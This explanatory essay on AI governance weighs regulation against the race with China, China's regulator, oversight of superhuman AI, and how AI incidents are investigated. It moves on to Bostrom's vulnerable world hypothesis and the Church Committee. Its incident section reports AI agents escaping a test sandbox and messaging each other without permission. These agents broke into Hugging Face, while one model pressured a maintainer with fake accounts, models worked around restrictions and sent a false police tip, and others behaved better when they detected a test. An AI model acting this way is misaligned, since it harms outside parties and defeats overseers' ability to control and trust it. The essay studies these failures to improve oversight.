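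The case for light regulation is mostly about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). On this view, American restraint would let a government that Americans trust even less take the lead. Customers may also switch to Chinese models. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. It argues that when an American model is shut off overnight, foreign customers learn not to depend on one. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the shift in the wider market, because its customers can switch models easily.

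The argument that regulation would let China catch up is strong against a unilateral pause but fairly weak against inspections, audits and incident reports. A 30-day review before release makes each model about a month late, but the delays do not accumulate if the company keeps working on the next model in the meantime. A country with a six-month lead would still be about five months ahead. A limit on training more capable models, however, could let a competitor catch up completely.

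### Limits agreed among companies

Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times. To make this a commitment, companies would have to agree on how capable a model may become before its developer must show adequate safeguards.

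They would also need a measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives probability p to each word that actually comes next. Its perplexity is

e^(−average of ln p)

If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Under a limit, no company's model could score below a set perplexity until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

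Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, though, and a company might find ways to game it. Companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

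Better measures might solve that problem, but companies would also need a way to check one another's figures. A developer that refused to join could overtake the rest, and competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shows that companies can police one another, but at the Peach Bottom plant it needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close the plant. No American AI regulator has a comparable legal power.

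### China's regulator

China already requires something close to a licence for generative AI. Since August 2023, companies offering it to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what content those products may produce. It warns that American officials who vetted models before release could gain similar leverage.

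This shows considerable regulatory capacity, though much of it is used to control speech. The official security assessment standard includes tests of whether a model produces politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so they do not cover a dangerous model kept inside a company's laboratory.

China's government may be widening its aims. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a study session of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, that the country should speed up work on AI laws and build systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies. That September, an updated version of China's official AI safety framework included a warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Such warnings make it harder to argue that China would race ahead whatever the United States did. But Xi's call for legislation did not itself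 create a law, and the framework is not binding.

Outsiders cannot see whether China's regulators test for dangerous abilities as carefully as for forbidden opinions, whether they would stop a project that the military wanted, or how many failures companies report privately. A Chinese journalist or judge who found a cover-up would have trouble exposing it, just as people in Sverdlovsk had trouble exposing the cover-up of the 1979 anthrax leak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries, cannot fill these gaps because it uses only public information and leaves out military AI. It found that fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

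Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download and test those models. This lets outsiders produce their own evidence, as they did when they measured nuclear fallout in baby teeth. They cannot do this with models that a company or the army keeps private, whether in China or the United States.

### When the overseer cannot follow the overseen

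All these systems assume that people can judge what they are overseeing. Rost argues that theories of government depend on rough equality of understanding between those who govern and those who are governed. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with limited authority over people and applies six tests, including whether it could be held to account and shut down. The AI fails four of them. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement withstand stress. The other two seem to need new political theory. One is the requirement that a government justify its power with reasons citizens can follow, and the other is that nobody be able to interfere unchecked in other people's lives, even if they behave kindly.

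Rost also argues that normally independent safeguards would start to fail together. Suppose a regulator, a court and a legislative committee each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same evaluation of the AI, and that evaluation misses the danger 20% of the time, all three miss it 20% of the time.

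Officials can block the release of an AI model without fully understanding it. Unlike a nuclear reactor, however, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. As models become more capable, officials will find it harder to tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good. Judging a model by its track record offers no protection if its first serious failure is a catastrophe.

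Governments can use AI to help oversee advanced AI. An AI system can read millions of lines of code or records of a model's actions, which a team of a few dozen people could not. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line even if no human could have discovered it. But nobody knows how to prove in this way that a model will not deceive its users.

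Some research suggests that a weaker overseer can still guide a stronger system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, who later spent four days as CAISI's director, and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from much weaker ones. They measured the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

(result − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

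If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers could score 90%, then a strong model that scores 78% after training on the weak model's answers has recovered 60% of the gap. With an added technique, a model of GPT-4's level trained on answers from one of GPT-2's level performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were worse when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers could also measure the weak model's mistakes because they knew the right answers, which a regulator overseeing a system beyond human understanding would not know.

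Most governments that use AI to oversee AI companies would have to get it from those same companies. If a regulator uses one of a company's models to inspect another, it may miss flaws that the two models share. Using a competitor's model reduces that risk, but companies that train on similar data with similar methods may still produce models with similar flaws. To check models independently, a government would need its own computing power, several models from different sources, and staff who can tell when the inspecting model is wrong.

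Some governments lack even a reliable list of the AI they use. Siegel Singh recounts in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (2026) how California's legislature ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems in state agencies. Officials surveyed the agencies in two rounds of emails and reported in 2025 that they had no such systems, although the state's unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score applicants for possible fraud.

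## Who investigates when an AI system causes harm or escapes its limits?

Officials who cannot follow an AI system in detail can still investigate its failures if somebody reports them. In 2026, several AI models took unrequested actions on real computer systems. In each case, the organisation running the model held most of the evidence, and no American or British agency had both the expertise and the legal power to take over the investigation.

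### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI had given the agents difficult hacking problems in a test environment with no permitted route to the internet, but they got out and looked for the answers elsewhere. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

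Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start exchanging messages without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees the messages and notices that agents have reached the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
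| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the June alert. OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents misbehave. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

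In early July the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The managers who dealt with it did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, so they fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests. The warnings before Three Mile Island also did not reach the people who could have used them.

The public first learned of the attack from the victim. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, or had never left OpenAI's network, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and disclose it.

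OpenAI then paused some of the training of its most capable models and promised closer monitoring. In October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, but engineers had already studied this incident, and a new one would be harder to catch.

### Other tests that reached the real world

Also in July, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute said no harm resulted.

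The institute published an analysis in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

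Here a government institute investigated a test of its own that had gone wrong. It deserves credit for its openness, but an outside investigator would have been better placed to ask whether the institute should have allowed internet access at all, for the same reason that the NTSB is separate from the FAA.

Anthropic had also found problems in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

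In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A false tip does little damage if officers ignore it, but the police had no practical way to discover that this one came from an AI company's test.

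### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a duty that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition. A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
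- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that escapes and hurts nobody may meet none of these conditions. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from close calls, but a law that requires reports only after harm occurs will miss many such incidents.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Developers must report loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it to California depends on how officials interpret the deception clause.

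Duties to report AI incidents are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The United States still has no federal requirement. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create one, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the bill would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models.

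### Warnings from inside

Employees can report what a company leaves out. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats, relying on reporting by The New York Times, say two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter.

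The same letter asks about three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. An investigator with access to both sides' records could settle much of the dispute.

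California's SB 53 would protect some disclosures of this kind. It forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law does not protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside researcher, and an employee may not know in advance whether a danger is serious enough to qualify. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

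Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, giving up his shares in the company, and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action.

Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Ted Cruz and White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with advocacy groups. Coxon said the decision was his own. Even if he had coordinated with them, that would have little bearing on how serious the danger is. His colleagues' agreement suggests that the belief is common among people who know the technology well, although they could all be mistaken.

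Coxon's warning was mostly a judgement about the future, and it reached the public at once. The OpenAI employees had described a specific fault that someone could check and repair, and they turned out to have good reason for concern, but the public learned of their report only after the break-in.

### What voluntary reviews leave out

OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That week includes the break-in but not the sighting in May or the alert in June. The analysis can therefore explain how the agents worked together, but not why the company let the tests continue.

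METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later reported gaps in how the company had watched its own agents.

Reviews like these supply skills that most governments lack, and they can start within days because they don't require a new law. But a reviewer that depends on a company's permission cannot force executives to testify or hand over records from another month. It may also fear losing future access if its report is harsh. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

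Lawsuits can compel evidence, and existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might apply. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal experts expect difficulties when no person intended an AI agent's action. Courts also act slowly, and a company can settle a case before the evidence becomes public.

### Letters from Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. They wrote separately to Anthropic and asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the companies' chief executives testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena.

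OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, but neither released the logs that the lawmakers had requested. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat leading the effort, called both responses insufficient. Anthropic had not said how often in the past year the models it used internally had acted outside their authorised limits. Casar could only set another deadline.

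Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, had more leverage. In September he opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two Democratic senators also wrote to OpenAI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, asked it to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models' safety, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

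Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards, and Hawley argued that developers should pay for the harm their agents cause. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

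Congress therefore got some answers and a public discussion, but most of the facts came from the companies. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committee chairs will then have the power to pursue the missing records. Hawley will lose his chair at that point, so his investigation may depend on whether a Democrat wants to continue it.

### Does the AI Act cover a private experiment?

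The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. The Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The research model that carried out most of the activity at Hugging Face was for internal use only, and OpenAI meant to keep its tests in a closed environment, so the company can argue that the exemption covers this research.

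The agents in OpenAI's incident attacked real systems, whatever OpenAI had intended, and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to customers that summer. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

An incident involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case for the Commission, and companies usually test their most capable models before selling them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Without safeguards on internal use, a company's legal duties could be weakest when it knows least about what its model can do.

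### Four ways to investigate

American proposals for a stronger investigator differ in who would serve on it and what it could demand. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a temporary committee of both houses because of the danger from AI systems that carry out AI research. Toh's (2026) Brennan Center paper, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, calls for a congressional investigation of systemic failures, leading to regulation. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a public-private commission. Arnold and Llerena want a permanent federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

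| Proposal | Members | Power to compel evidence | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint select committee | Senators and representatives | Yes, if both houses grant it | Both houses must first create it | Free of the companies but not of party politics |
| Congressional investigation | Members of Congress and their staff | Yes, through committee subpoenas | Existing committees could start at once | The majority party controls it |
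| Baird's commission | Legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups and experts | Baird does not specify any | First report after six months | AI developers would have seats |
| Standing incident board | Specialist investigators | Yes | Slow to create, then ready for each incident | Depends on appointments and funding |

A select committee would let a few legislators and their staff specialise. Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman, argued for one in the House that could put witnesses under oath and hold public hearings. Some members worry that it would clash with existing committees. Earlier congressional working groups on AI produced recommendations but little legislation.

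Baird's commission is better suited to designing regulation than to establishing what happened in a particular test. It would consider what the government should do, what developers should be responsible for, how they should share information, and which agreements to seek abroad, including with China. Developers' knowledge would help with those questions, but a company should not help judge its own accident. A commission without subpoena power would also have the same trouble obtaining logs that Casar had.

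A standing board would best fill the gap that these incidents exposed, since there will probably be more of them. Arnold and Llerena propose that the board investigate only after clear triggers, limit each investigation to the incident, and protect some confidential information. A trigger that required an injury would have excluded every incident described here, but one that included every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction might give the board more cases than it could handle. Congress could require reports of all serious escapes and let the board choose which to investigate. It would also need to make companies preserve their logs, as airlines must preserve wreckage, because the board will have little to examine if a company has already deleted them.

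Creating such a board could take Congress a year or more. An ordinary congressional investigation could begin in January 2027 and collect the records of the 2026 incidents in the meantime.

### Can a capable state make failures harder to see?

Better government might not make more failures public. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that an efficient administration can absorb its mistakes before the public notices them. The title refers to officials in imperial China who gained power by controlling which documents reached the emperor. Niu thinks AI systems that select evidence and draft decisions could gain similar power over the officials who sign them.

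Niu tested part of this idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether a public database recorded any AI incident in a country in a given year. Niu measured capacity with a United Nations index, from 0 to 1, of how fully governments provide services online. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady yearly trend.

A 0.1 increase in the index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. The estimate is very uncertain because it covers only ten countries, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of 1 point. A different model gave a clearer result, but it could use only the six countries that had years both with and without a recorded incident. Online services had no detectable effect on the number of incidents per person.

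Niu calls the test a plausibility probe, and it cannot support much more than that. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so many of the 80 yearly observations contain no new measurement of capacity. The database depends on press coverage, so a country that hides failures looks the same in it as one that has fewer. Above all, putting tax forms online is very different from inspecting an AI company. The study gives no reason to think that better-staffed regulators would make dangerous models less visible.

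Niu's Australian example is more persuasive. Until 2019, the Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing, and left them to prove the government wrong. The administration's ability to match records in bulk also allowed it to make the same mistake about huge numbers of people. Individual complaints did not stop the scheme for years. The Labor Party promised a royal commission while in opposition and set one up in 2022, after winning an election.

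## Can a state prevent catastrophe without becoming a danger itself?

The Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of Australians because their government was good at matching records. A government able to stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction would need much greater powers over its citizens, and could use those powers to do much more harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

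Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot un-invent a technology.

Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilization partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists there could not have kept the method secret for long, and some of the people who learned it would have used it.

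His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

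1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to co-operate, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

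Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause it | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to emissions |
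| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks that nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Stopping technological development would avoid black balls, but it would have to stop almost everywhere, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe in itself. Governments could slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective research. This would give them more time, but it is not a lasting solution if defence stays harder than attack.

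Changing people's motives would help even less against a weapon that anyone can make. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 would reduce the chance of devastation only from 100% to about 92% (log 5,000 ÷ log 10,000). Bostrom reasons the same way and estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

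That leaves policing and global governance. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. If a single pathogen release could kill billions, every country would have to take part, so some institution would need the power to make reluctant countries join.

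Bostrom does not recommend building this. He calls his argument a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits. His practical suggestions are much milder, such as requiring background checks in certain biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine.

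He worries that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". A partial safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve any use of it.

### Could surveillance do the job?

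If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, about 8,000 people worldwide would. A system that caught 99.9% of them would miss eight. The world could survive losing eight cities, but it might not survive eight engineered pandemics. If the system also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Before any attack, hardly anyone would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but Bostrom expects that the public would after a few great cities had been destroyed.

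Better vaccines, masks and air filters might protect people without watching them. By definition, such defences fail to contain a type 1 technology, but nobody can know in advance whether a given pathogen will be one. Someone who favours rapid progress could therefore argue for developing defences as fast as possible instead of building a police state. Good defences make total surveillance less necessary, but they may not arrive in time, because a vaccine protects nobody until it reaches them and an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once.

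Surveillance also does little about governments, which have built the most destructive weapons so far. Bostrom recounts that scientists warned President Roosevelt about the bomb and the United States responded by building one. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme. Bostrom admits that domestic surveillance may not help with type 2a dangers, in which powerful actors have incentives to use destructive technology. It could even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks the opposite is just as plausible.

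Bostrom's answer to dangerous states is global governance, which could forbid them all to use the technology. A world government would have no foreign rivals and so less reason to join an arms race. But it would still have subjects to control, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rearm. A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may also fail to use it well. Governments could already stop subsidising pollution within their own borders, and many do not.

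### A tyranny with no outside world

A world government could also become a tyranny that nobody could end. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that Toby Ord calls one version of this an enforced, unrecoverable dystopia and treats it as an existential risk. The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Caplan distinguished totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's and Mao's from ordinary dictatorships. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), he asked whether such totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by lucky accident. He concluded that their main weakness was succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions starved, but less committed leaders followed them. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping turned to markets, and Gorbachev's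 reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Senior officials lost faith in totalitarian systems partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because it would have no rivals and its officials would have no other society to compare it with.

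Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make such regimes last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a country afraid. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. His argument therefore counts more against Bostrom's proposal for global governance than against Bostrom's proposal for policing. Still, a system that recorded every private conversation would surely also help a ruler find those sceptics.

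Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. He admitted that these were guesses, but they make it possible to compare the two dangers.

If his figures are right and such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, world government adds about 25 percentage points of risk over a thousand years. If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk applied to every century, the risk over a thousand years would be about 84% (1 − (5/6)^10), and world government would have to remove about 30% of that to be worthwhile. If the risk were only 0.1% a century, the total would be about 1%, and even eliminating it could not justify the danger of tyranny. Ord does not expect the present level of risk to last, so the truth may lie between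 these cases. The comparison depends mostly on an estimate of existential risk that nobody can check.

Caplan accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he doubted that it was, and wrote in Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate countries. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might become. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, sees a libertarian bias in such worries and points out that anarchy has risks too.

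Countries can co-operate against one danger without merging. Bostrom partly credits treaties for limiting nuclear weapons to nine states, and inspectors check reactors in countries that remain independent. Because the countries stay separate, each still has the outside world that Caplan values. But such arrangements are weaker than what Bostrom has in mind. The superpowers understood the danger throughout the Cold War and still never agreed to give up their arsenals.

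### The narrow corridor

Caplan would keep new technologies in private hands and governments under heavy scrutiny. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that a weak state also threatens liberty, and that people are free only where state and society are both strong.

*The Narrow Corridor*, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, plots the power of the state against the power of society. Where the state is much stronger, as in China, it dominates its people. Where society is much stronger, no state can keep order, and people live with feuds or under rigid customs. In the narrow diagonal corridor between these two regions, a capable state has to answer to an organised public.

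Inside the corridor, competition strengthens both the state and society. When the state takes on a new task, people organise to watch it, and because they can watch it, they are willing to let it do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Outside the corridor, the weaker side is so far behind that it gains little by competing, so it falls further back.

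The theory implies that inspectors of dangerous technology should gain power no faster than courts, legislators and journalists gain the ability to oversee them. It does not establish how much power or oversight is enough.

Critics find the theory easier to illustrate than to test. Most of the evidence consists of historical stories that Acemoglu and Robinson selected, from ancient Athens to modern Latin America. Neither axis has an agreed unit, so analysts may judge whether a country was in the corridor by what happened to it later. Society is also not a single actor, and a well-organised public can help a tyrant as well as resist one. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth found that the Nazi Party recruited faster in German towns with more clubs and associations.

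### The Church Committee

The United States has tried to bring secret powers back under control. In December 1974, The New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, although the law barred it from domestic security work. The next month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Over 15 months it interviewed about 800 people and examined 110,000 documents. It found abuses under presidents of both parties:

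- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) secretly disrupted lawful political groups. It sent Martin Luther King recordings from hidden microphones, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.
- The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies between 1947 and 1975.
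- The CIA kept about 11 grams of a deadly shellfish toxin after President Nixon had ordered the destruction of such stocks.

The toxin is a small but direct example of the problem with relying on governments to give up dangerous technology. After the president renounced the weapon, people in his own administration kept some.

The Senate and the House then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress also set up a secret court that must approve surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States.

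In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The surveillance court had been approving the collection since 2006, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. That March, Senator Ron Wyden had publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

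The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally heard only the government's side. By the end of 2012 it had rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although it made the government change many others. It also depended on the NSA for its facts, even though a surveillance court needs independent information. In 2009 the government told the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers and other identifiers on an NSA alert list met the standard the court had set.

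After the leak, a federal privacy board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and let the court hear from outside lawyers in important new cases. The board has been easy to weaken. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to act.

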